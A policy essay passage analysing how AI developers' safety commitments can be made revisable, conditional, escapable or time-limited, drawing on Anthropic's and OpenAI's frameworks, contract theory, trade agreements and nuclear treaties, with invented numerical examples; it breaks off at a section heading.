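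This can wipe out the value of waiting. Suppose that after ten years the decision about the valley passes to a construction company that profits from the dam in either case. It will build regardless of what has been learned, so the average value of waiting falls from £18 million to £2 million. That eliminates all £16 million of quasi-option value, and the public would have done better to build at the start. The freedom to revise is valuable only if whoever holds it would act on unwelcome news as well as welcome news.

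Karnofsky responds that people should judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is a worse one. He says it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons. He wants the process to be somewhat difficult, though less so than it was for this revision, which he says took a year of effort. But a slow process does not separate good reasons from bad ones. By his own account, it held up a change he considers an improvement, and a company determined to make a bad change could wait just as long. Outsiders can criticise a revision, but under Anthropic's policy they have no power to block it.

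Publicity is a stronger answer to the objection. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must state in its Risk Report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Karnofsky had already seen a report make staff more careful. After Anthropic published an account of its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues who discussed changing them often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and press for better ones. Having to explain changes publicly makes a self-serving revision more embarrassing, if outsiders can tell when an explanation is poor. He concedes that the policy's text does not force a company to write a good report.

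Even if a pledge fixes the threshold, managers can still persuade themselves that the model has not reached it. This is a good argument against fixed pledges if the developer assesses its own models, but a weak one if outsiders run the tests.

A regulator or an independent trustee, rather than the developer, could also have the final say over revisions. The public would still benefit from new information, and the company could not release itself from its commitments. This answers the objection, but developers would lose the freedom they now have to revise their own commitments. It also depends on finding someone who knows enough to judge proposed changes and is willing to refuse bad ones.

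### Why courts let people change their contracts

Schmitz replied to Jolls with a model in which a contract that nobody can change reduces the two parties' total gain.

In his model, an employer hires a worker with no savings for two successive jobs. In one of his numerical examples, read in thousands of pounds, success on each job is worth £6,000 to the employer. Working hard on a job is as bad for the worker as losing £1,000, and it raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. The employer cannot see her effort, and cannot fine her for failure because she has no money, so to get her to work hard it has to offer a bonus of £2,500 for each success. She then works hard on both jobs. Over the two jobs, the employer expects to make £5,600, and she expects to gain £2,000 after allowing for her effort.

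The employer can make more by threatening to offer no bonus for the second job if the first one fails. This gives the worker an extra reason to succeed at the first job, so the employer can cut the bonus for that job to £1,500. Its expected profit rises to £6,320 and her gain falls to £1,000. Their combined gain falls from £7,600 to £7,320 because after a failure she has no reason to work hard on the second job.

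The threat works only if the employer and the worker cannot change the contract. Once the first job has failed, the employer expects £2,400 from the second job if the worker makes no effort, and £2,800 if it restores the bonus, so it will want to restore the bonus. She will gladly agree. She can foresee this, so the threat does not motivate her, and the employer might as well offer both bonuses from the start. A court that refuses to enforce a ban on renegotiation removes a threat that was profitable for the employer but wasteful overall.

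Enforcement can also be better with the same numbers. Suppose the employer could earn £6,000 from another project. It would hire the worker if it could use the threat, since £6,320 is more than £6,000, but without the threat it would choose the other project. In that case, the total would fall from £7,320 to £6,000, and the worker would get nothing. Schmitz concludes that the better rule depends on the circumstances.

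His model has no third parties, so it gives no reason to let two AI developers release each other from a promise that protects the public. It also depends on the worker's lack of money. If she could pay the employer at the outset, the two would choose the most productive contract and divide the proceeds. The model still gives a reason to be suspicious when a powerful party asks for terms that nobody can change. Davis similarly warns that a firm could use immutable contracts to keep competitors out of its market. An AI developer that had already met a safety threshold might welcome making it permanent if newcomers would struggle to meet it.

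Davis also asks why so few businesses seem to want immutable contracts when they could get something close to them. The simplest method is to promise a third party a large payment if the contract ever changes. This method fails because the third party gets nothing unless there is a change, and so will accept a smaller sum to allow one. Requiring many people's consent works better. Some government bonds require every bondholder to agree before the borrower can change the main terms, and North American sports leagues use collective agreements to limit how far a player and a team can renegotiate their own contract.

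His proposed trust, which would hold the gains from any change, combines these ideas. The trustee can sue for the money but cannot waive the debt, and the beneficiaries cannot sell their interests. The other party to the contract receives a share of what the trustee recovers, so it has a reason to report a secret change.

Lawyers already know most of the parts of Davis's device, so he doubts that ignorance explains why it has not caught on. Some Canadian financial trusts, for example, name all the members of a local charity as beneficiaries so that nobody can collect the unanimous consent needed to end the trust early. Davis still calls his evidence of low demand "far from conclusive". He asked only a small group of New York lawyers and the audiences at his talks, and some businesses may never have tried to ban changes because they expected the courts to ignore the ban.

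One reason Davis gives for low demand applies directly to AI. People often want to forbid some changes and allow others, but cannot describe the difference in advance. Davis imagines a software developer whose pay depends on how many people visit a website. She and her client might want to allow changes to her pay after an unusually severe downturn, but find it hard to define one beforehand. Karnofsky has the same trouble with pauses. He thinks there could be circumstances in which Anthropic should pause on its own, but they depend on the politics of the time and on what evidence of danger the company could show, and he has very little confidence that he could write them into a policy.

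## Commitments that bind only under stated conditions

Despite the difficulty that Karnofsky describes, developers and their advisers have written conditions into many safety commitments that determine when they apply and when they lapse. An outside enforcer can hold a developer to such a commitment, but whenever its conditions are not met, the developer is free under the original terms and needs nobody's consent.

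As with any pledge that a developer interprets for itself, it matters as much who certifies the trigger as what the trigger is.

### Conditions about the model

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

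He calls the "if" part a tripwire. A model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in forms that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep such a model, which probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

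People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous AI models will arrive can sign the same if-then commitment. Those who expect such models soon expect the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never expect to pay for little more than testing. A promise to pause in 2027 would need rewriting if the dangerous ability had not appeared by then, but an if-then commitment would just have no effect yet. If-then commitments therefore allow for uncertainty about timing, but the developer still needs to change the terms if the commitment names the wrong ability or requires a safeguard that nobody can build.

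Certifying the trigger is hard. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model over a messaging service, find out where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into automated tests. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, and many just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

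Answering quiz questions about weapons is easier than guiding someone through making one, so a bad score is reassuring but a good score is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose that one new model in twenty has the dangerous ability, and that 99 per cent of models with it do well on the quiz, as do 60 per cent of models without it. A model that does badly then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, while one that does well has an 8 per cent chance. If a good score were enough to trigger a pause, the developer would stop more than eleven harmless models for every dangerous one. If it were not enough, the developer would have to run slower tests and decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

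Tests can also miss an ability that different prompts or extra tools would bring out, or overrate a model that has only memorised the answers. Karnofsky wants experienced testers who try hard to get a model's best performance. He also suggests a buffer, so that safeguards become due when a model seems close to the tripwire. A bigger buffer catches more dangerous models in time but also stops more harmless ones.

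Developers have differed in how firmly they tie safeguards to triggers. In 2024 OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still rated "high" for risk after safeguards, and barred further development of one that rated "critical". Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which safeguards to apply. A model could therefore reach one of DeepMind's thresholds without any particular safeguard being required.

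An if-then commitment of this kind also does nothing about the cost of pausing alone, which helped to persuade Anthropic to drop its pledge.

### Conditions about rivals

A matching commitment requires a developer to keep a safeguard only while named rivals keep it too. Suppose two developers would each gain £3 billion if both adopted a safeguard, because they would avoid an accident that would ruin their shared market. If neither adopts it, neither gains anything. If only one adopts it, that developer loses £4 billion in sales and its rival gains £5 billion.

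If the first developer promises to adopt the safeguard whatever the second does, the second earns the most, £5 billion, by going without it. If the first promises only to match the second, the second has to choose between £3 billion with the safeguard and nothing without it, so it adopts the safeguard. The condition keeps the first developer from having to adopt the safeguard alone and removes the second's reason to go without it.

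This works only if the rival would rather have both companies safe than neither, and Karnofsky doubts that this is true of some developers. The first developer must also notice quickly when the second drops its safeguard, or the second will collect much of the £5 billion before anyone responds. If both companies promise "I will if you will", they can both keep their word by doing nothing, so they need a starting date or somebody to announce that everyone is ready.

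Anthropic's policy has made its commitments depend on rivals' conduct in two opposite ways. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy required strong safeguards but let the company lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Since February 2026, the policy has required less and promised stronger safeguards only if others adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if Anthropic has strong evidence of them and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this last pledge and would like other companies to copy it.

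Because the two rules have different starting points, a developer without evidence about its rivals keeps its strong safeguards under the old rule but never has to adopt them under the new one. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

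A developer applying a matching commitment must know what its rivals' models can do and how well those rivals protect the models from theft. It can test a rival's released model, but not one that the rival uses only internally. It can see even less of a rival's security, and publishing the details might help thieves.

OpenAI wants developers to compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over N pieces

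perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI says it will publish its progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Developers would have to use the same texts and units, since their models divide text differently. Perplexity would then help them compare their models' capabilities, but not their safeguards.

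Poor information can end a matching commitment even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer promises to keep a safeguard as long as five named rivals keep theirs, and each quarter it has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a given rival has stopped. The chance that it never makes this mistake in two years is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent, so the promise is more likely than not to lapse. Naming fewer rivals would make the promise last longer, but would leave the developer exposed to competition from the companies it left out.

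An inspector with access to every company could reduce both problems by confirming that safeguards are in place without revealing how they work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside each leading developer with access like an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also thought governments might have to exempt some safety cooperation from competition law. Without such an exemption, a developer might hesitate to name its competitors in a binding promise, because a pact between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel.

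### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a developer depart from its promise in stated circumstances, usually for a stated penalty. The developer is bound from the start and has to invoke the clause to get out, whereas a matching commitment requires nothing of it until its rivals act.

A clause in METR's 2023 proposal let a developer with less careful rivals continue scaling, but only if it openly declared that doing so was unsafe.

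Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception in a footnote. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund describe how the second version broadened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

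Under the original footnote, the developer whose security work is six months late would still have had to pause, even if an ordinary commercial rival was about to release a similar model. The broader clause would have let it continue if that rival's safeguards were weaker. The exception had come to cover ordinary competition, which is when a developer most wants to escape its commitment.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can see whether a system has been released,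 whereas they would have had to take Anthropic's word that a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold. But OpenAI itself judges whether its adjustment would add to the risk.

Williams and Freund think a company in this position would be tempted to argue that the increase in risk was small even when it was not. This is one of their reasons for thinking that openly dropping the pause pledge was better than keeping it and invoking the exception.

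Honest companies can reach the same bad result. Suppose an attacker needs help from only one unguarded model, and two companies have each released one. Either company can truthfully say that guarding its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use the other company's. By this measure neither adds any risk, even though together they created all of it. Each company that loosens its safeguards gives the next one grounds to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay above its rival's standard slows this process, but if every other developer stays just above the least careful one, they may all end up near that developer's level.

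Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on a comparison with other companies' risks. The staff who built the model still gather the evidence, but they do not make the final judgement.

### Putting a price on escape

Governments have long used escape clauses in trade agreements. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government may temporarily raise trade barriers when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. It should offer compensation to the countries that lose sales, and if the governments cannot agree on compensation, those countries may eventually raise barriers in return.

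Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled why governments would want an escape clause in a trade agreement. In the model, two governments gain from keeping trade barriers low over many periods, but in any period either may come under unexpected pressure from industries at home. Without an escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation can collapse. The clause lets it instead raise its barriers for a time, accept an agreed penalty and return to cooperating.

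Governments will use an escape clause so often that the agreement achieves little if the penalty for using it is too small, and will break the agreement instead if the penalty is too large. A penalty between these extremes makes the agreement last longer and easier to reach, because governments can sign without fearing that one bad year will ruin them. (Lohmann's model of a central bank that the government can overrule by accepting a penalty has a similar result.) A government accepts the penalty because it wants the other government to keep cooperating, so the institution's main task is to confirm that it has done so.

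The trade model is a useful but incomplete comparison for AI. Suppose a pause usually costs a developer £40 million but occasionally costs £2 billion, and escaping the commitment costs £100 million. The developer will pause in ordinary cases and pay to escape in the expensive ones. In the trade model, both governments want roughly this, since each tolerates the other's escape in exchange for the same right. But a pause may cost £2 billion because the test has wrongly stopped a harmless product, or because the product is both very profitable and dangerous. A flat price lets the developer escape in either case, and the public bears the risk without gaining any right in return. A price that rose with the danger would be better, but somebody independent would have to measure the danger.

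METR's version partly does this, because a company that declares its own work unsafe may alarm customers and staff and attract regulators. It will probably suffer more if people have good reason to believe the declaration. The other clauses are less burdensome. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment but does not have to call its work unsafe, and Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation, which it might have done anyway. Unlike a payment, a declaration also warns the public, but only if the company cannot soften the wording when it makes the declaration.

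### The legislative proposals of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for laws on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule for pacing development as a whole. If a legislature adopted them, a developer could no longer release itself from its commitments, but someone could still change the terms of each.

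Amodei's proposed rule for pacing AI development is an if-then commitment with a public enforcer. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him proposing "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that he now prefers thresholds run by a qualified agency because they reward developers for making models safer.

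A bad threshold would be easier to correct if Congress let an agency set it, because the agency could raise or lower the figure as tests improved. Only Congress could change a 50 per cent success rate written into the statute, and a mistake might last for years.

Under the testing principle, government agencies or testers they license would examine models, and the government could block a release or even an internal training run. Parekh points out that, together with the thresholds, this comes close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would protect developers from a careless block, but it might also make officials slower to lift a block that proved mistaken.

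Risk assessments and embedded evaluators are less of a problem. A developer would have to assess a frontier model whenever it started training the model or using it internally, and the evaluators would check the developer's safety practices much as bank examiners check a bank's. Only a legislature could remove these duties. But they can stay useful when ideas about the danger change, because they require a company to investigate and report, not to reach a particular test score or use a particular safeguard.

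The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor, which would give people time to study the new model. The trigger is an advance in capability, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. But someone would still have to decide which advances are large enough to count, and a developer might avoid the wait by making many smaller ones.

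The wait also ends on schedule, whatever the study has found, unless someone can extend it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Amodei would let a qualified agency extend it. That power would make the delay more like an if-then commitment, since the agency could hold back a model that alarmed it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps, which include a delay to its next model, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has said the wait could grow. Anthropic could also shorten or end it.

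Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The figures depend on one speculative model of AI progress, but it is plausible that a company could fully obey the rule and lose little speed.

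Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". A single state legislature could then add stricter duties, but it could not excuse a developer from the federal ones, which only Congress could loosen.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could change as people became more capable and confidence in safety techniques grew. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model reliably.

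This is another if-then design, and OpenAI states in advance two conditions for revising it. Both would raise the limits. It gives no condition for lowering them, such as discovering that a trusted monitoring method does not work. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes the company's concession that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

The two companies differ most over who would exercise that judgement. Amodei gives it to a public agency. Parekh finds no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in OpenAI's essay. OpenAI is not opposed to regulation in general, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and checks before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In November it asked the other leading developers to join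 it in committing never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. Without an enforcer, each developer would decide for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient.

Some legislators want a ban without conditions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Congress could repeal the ban like any other statute. But a developer that believed it had learned to control such a system would need both houses to vote for repeal, because there would be no test it could pass or agency it could persuade to lift the ban.

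## Commitments that expire or must be renewed

A sunset clause ends a commitment on a set date unless somebody renews it. If Congress passed the permanent ban on superintelligent AI that Casar and Sanders want, opponents would need a new law to end it. With a ten-year limit, the ban would lapse unless its supporters passed a new law to keep it. Until the limit is reached, the developer has no more freedom than under a permanent rule.

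*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) notes that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is what happens if the legislature does nothing. This matters because blocking a law is usually easier than passing one. When the first US Congress debated a tax on imports, Elbridge Gerry argued that without a time limit, the president or one house of Congress could block its repeal.

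Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in public, and that each vote would give their opponents a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this argument plausible but not certain, because legislators may pass a law more readily if it is temporary and examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

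### Time to learn

A legislature that has to renew a law can use what it has learned since passing the first version. Gersen thinks this is most useful when the first version is likely to be wrong. If it was probably right, a sunset clause adds the work of another vote and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

The first rules written for a new risk are often wrong. People tend to overestimate dangers that are recent and vivid, and politicians find it hard to resist their demands for action. A temporary law lets politicians act at once and reconsider when people are calmer. The public may also have underestimated the danger before, so acting quickly is not always an overreaction. Gersen concludes that legislators should normally prefer temporary laws for newly recognised risks. An AI threshold might be too strict if it was written just after an alarming incident, or too lax if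 it was written in a quiet year, and an expiry date would force someone to review it in either case.

Gersen also expects companies to be more honest with legislators they will have to face again, but his own main example counts against this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for a limited time. Insurers and their supporters described terrorism as a new risk that nobody could price. They said little about the industry's earlier requests for similar help with natural disasters, which Gersen calls an embarrassment for part of his theory. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, rejects more of the theory, arguing that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process.

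### A treaty that became permanent

Governments face a similar choice when they sign treaties. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models two states that do not know how the gains from an agreement will be divided between them. The less they know, the more they benefit from a short agreement that they can renegotiate after some experience. But they learn less from that experience if other events, which Koremenos calls noise, also affect the results.

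Noise would make it very hard to tell whether an AI pledge was working. If a pledge cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of three years without an accident would rise from 73 to 86 per cent. After three safe years, someone who had initially thought the pledge equally likely to work this well or do nothing would put the chance that it worked at only 54 per cent.

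Koremenos tested her ideas on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, explains why the treaty originally had a time limit. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had none. But West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind in nuclear technology, and Switzerland thought an unlimited promise hardly conceivable in a field changing so quickly. Italy's delegate warned that an "iron corset" that could not adjust to history might burst. West Germany wanted a limit of five or ten years, but the drafters settled on 25, about as long as the nuclear age had lasted.

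The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required a majority of its members to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not vote to let it lapse. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes the conference that made the decision in April and May 1995. The conference ended in a "package deal", and the treaty became permanent.

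Some of the early objections had proved mistaken. For example, the treaty had not obstructed European integration, as some governments had feared it would. But the European allies also changed their minds because the United States had given them military help and security guarantees, and because nuclear weapons had come to seem less desirable. The time limit gave governments a chance both to learn which objections were mistaken and to resolve some of the others.

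By 1995, the main opponents of making the treaty permanent were non-aligned countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. When it became permanent, they lost the leverage of a future vote on extending it. Members still hold review conferences, but Völkerrechtsblog (2026) reports that the latest, which ended in May 2026, reached no consensus, as in 2015 and 2022. A dispute over the conflict with Iran contributed to that failure. But the treaty also continues whether or not a review succeeds, so members satisfied with it have little reason to compromise.

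### A treaty that lapsed

The New START treaty came up for renewal at a much worse time. From 2011, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of weapons movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

New START had a ten-year term, and in 2021 the United States and Russia extended it for five more. Russia suspended its part in the inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). President Putin later supported another extension, but President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

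Trump promised "a better agreement" and wanted China to join it (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but announced no new limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*).

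A permanent treaty might not have saved the inspections, which Russia had already stopped. But Trump would have had to withdraw from a permanent treaty, whereas he could end this one by letting it expire. NPR reports that experts did not expect an immediate arms race, so the harm from the lapse is still unclear.

A pact between AI developers could expire when competition is fiercest, which is when they would need it most and be least willing to renew it.

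### How long a term should last

The best term length depends on how fast a commitment goes out of date and how much each renewal costs. In this invented example, costs are in millions of pounds. A correct threshold becomes wrong at a rate of h a year, and a wrong one costs c a year until somebody corrects it. Each renewal costs r and corrects any error.

If a term lasts T years, renewals cost r/T a year. The chance that the threshold goes wrong during a term is about hT, and if it does, it stays wrong for half the term on average. That costs chT²/2 per term, or chT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is therefore roughly

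r/T + chT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2r/(ch)).

Suppose a renewal costs 4 and a wrong threshold costs 40 a year. If a threshold goes wrong about once in twenty years (h = 0.05), the best term is two years. If it goes wrong about once in two years (h = 0.5), the best term is 7.6 months.

Each renewal also risks losing a good pledge. If there is a 10 per cent chance of losing a pledge worth 100, the expected loss is 10, which raises r, the cost of a renewal, from 4 to 14.

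| Rate at which thresholds go wrong (h) | Cost of a renewal (r) | Best term, rough formula | Best term, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 4 | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.05 a year | 14 | 3.7 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 a year | 4 | 7.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 0.5 a year | 14 | 14 months | 18 months |

The formula is rough when hT is not small because it treats a threshold that is already wrong as if it could go wrong again. This makes long terms look worse than they are. The exact figures correct for this, assuming that a sound threshold is equally likely to go wrong at any time.

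Tests of AI models can go out of date quickly, which favours short terms, but longer terms are better if developers are likely to let good pledges lapse. A rule that made good pledges less likely to lapse at renewal would therefore make more frequent renewals practical. In the example with h at 0.5, cutting the chance of losing the pledge from 10 to 1 per cent would shorten the best term from 14 months to about 8.5 by the rough formula.

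A pledge could also come up for renewal each time training computation grew by a set multiple, like the tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy, rather than on a fixed date. Terms would then get shorter when progress sped up. But a developer that wanted to escape its pledge could make it expire sooner by training a larger model.

### What goes wrong as expiry approaches

A developer has less reason to respect a pledge that is about to end. If the developer's security work is six months late and the pledge has four months left, managers can put off the required test until the pledge lapses.

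The problem is worse for two developers that keep a pact only because each fears losing the other's cooperation. On the pact's last day, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to comply the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. A good chance of renewal can prevent this by giving both something to lose.

An expiry date can also discourage companies from preparing. In the earlier example, the company hired extra security engineers only if a missed deadline would probably lead to a pause, so it will not hire them if it expects the pledge to lapse first. Gersen warns that this can mislead the people deciding on renewal. They may let a temporary rule expire because it achieved little, even though companies would have made expensive changes under a permanent one.

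*After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can influence behaviour after they end, including behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. Expired safety commitments may have similar effects. A developer would probably not dismiss its security team on the day its pledge lapsed, though it might stop expanding the team.

Whoever gains from a lapse has the advantage in negotiating a renewal. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of temporary laws and finds that it depends on the permanent policy that would otherwise apply and whether key legislators can accept that policy. The same would be true of an AI pledge. Suppose a developer must pause at a 50 per cent success rate on a test and would prefer a threshold of 70. If a lapse would leave no threshold, a regulator may have to accept 70. But if a lapse would bring in a threshold of 40 per cent, the developer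 needs a new agreement, and the regulator can insist on 50.

Renewal may also become routine. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax exemption for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Gersen therefore rejects the idea that legislatures renew everything automatically, though he had only scattered examples and no systematic study. In the 1970s, many American states adopted sunset laws that forced regular reviews of their agencies. The reviews were expensive, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought they had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway.

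A careless renewal lets an error continue for another full term. With a two-year term and h at 0.05, a wrong threshold lasts one year on average if every renewal corrects it. If each renewal corrects only half of the wrong thresholds still in place, the average rises to three years, and the total yearly cost in the example doubles from 4 to 8.

### Safer ways to renew

The simplest protection against an accidental lapse is to renew a commitment automatically unless someone objects. Italy proposed this for the NPT. The treaty would have continued for further terms of equal length, but any state could have left at the end of a term by giving six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected the idea because it would have made leaving too easy. An AI developer with the same right could drop its pledge unilaterally every few years.

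Some countries proposed other arrangements in 1995. Under a "green-light" extension, members would have had to vote for each new period, whereas under a "red-light" extension, each period would have begun unless they voted to stop it. A red-light rule would keep an AI pledge from lapsing through deadlock or neglect. It would also keep a bad threshold in place, so it works best with a serious review.

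A commitment that expires should be reviewed well before its expiry date by someone who does not profit from the result. The reviewer would need access to records of the developer's tests and incidents, and would have to publish its findings early enough for others to challenge them. A 1979 bill introduced by Senator Edward Kennedy tried to stop legislators from ignoring reviews. The president would have sent Congress recommendations about groups of federal agencies, and if the committees did not act within a year, each house would have had to vote on them. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. But the old framework remains in force if the review changes nothing, so the law puts little pressure on developers to correct mistakes.

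Kennedy's bill would have spread the reviews over several years. A developer's commitments could likewise expire at different times, with the threshold for biological weapons expiring one year and the one for cyberattacks the next. A single bad year would then endanger only part of the policy. But the developer and its regulator would always be negotiating something, and they would find it harder to trade a concession on one threshold for a concession on another.

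Notice periods guard against sudden changes of mind. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how a moratorium on American and Soviet nuclear tests collapsed when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change is much slower. Countries could not begin to withdraw until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to give a year's notice. Trump announced an American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined under his successor after only 107 days outside the agreement.

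A year's notice could similarly outlast the commercial pressure to release a particular AI model. But it would keep a mistaken threshold in place for a year after everyone had recognised the mistake. In the earlier example, that delay would cost £40 million.

An asymmetric amendment rule avoids some of that delay by making a commitment easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, a developer might be allowed to lower its threshold from 50 to 40 per cent immediately, but need an outside enforcer's consent and six months' notice to raise it to 60. Amodei's federal floor would work similarly, whereas OpenAI's proposal leans towards loosening, because it states conditions for raising its limits but none for lowering them. The case for making loosening harder is option value, since an unnecessary precaution is usually easier to undo than a dangerous release.

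Such a rule can make a commitment steadily stricter even when the danger stays the same. Suppose the right threshold never changes, but test results are noisy. At each review, the results are equally likely to favour raising or lowering the threshold by five points. If the developer makes every reduction but gets permission for only one increase in four, the threshold falls by nearly two points per review on average, from 50 to about 35 per cent after eight reviews.

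It can also be hard to tell which changes count as loosening. If Anthropic relaxed its limits on outgoing data and spent the savings on the smaller security improvements that Karnofsky feared it had neglected, its models might be safer even though it had weakened one of its promises. An outside enforcer would have to judge both changes together.

A time limit can correct the drift if the rules for renewal differ from the rules for amendments. Between renewals, loosening a threshold would be harder than tightening it. At each renewal, an independent reviewer would choose the threshold that best fit the evidence, without favoring the existing one or a stricter one. The existing threshold would stay in force until the reviewer decided, so the developer could not gain by delaying the review.

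## A worked comparison of fixed, revisable and reviewed commitments

An independent reviewer can stop a developer from loosening a good threshold, but may also keep a bad one in force. The example below uses invented numbers to compare review with a pledge that nobody can change and one that the developer can change at will. The real values could be very different, but the arithmetic helps identify which ones matter.

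### Three pledges in numbers

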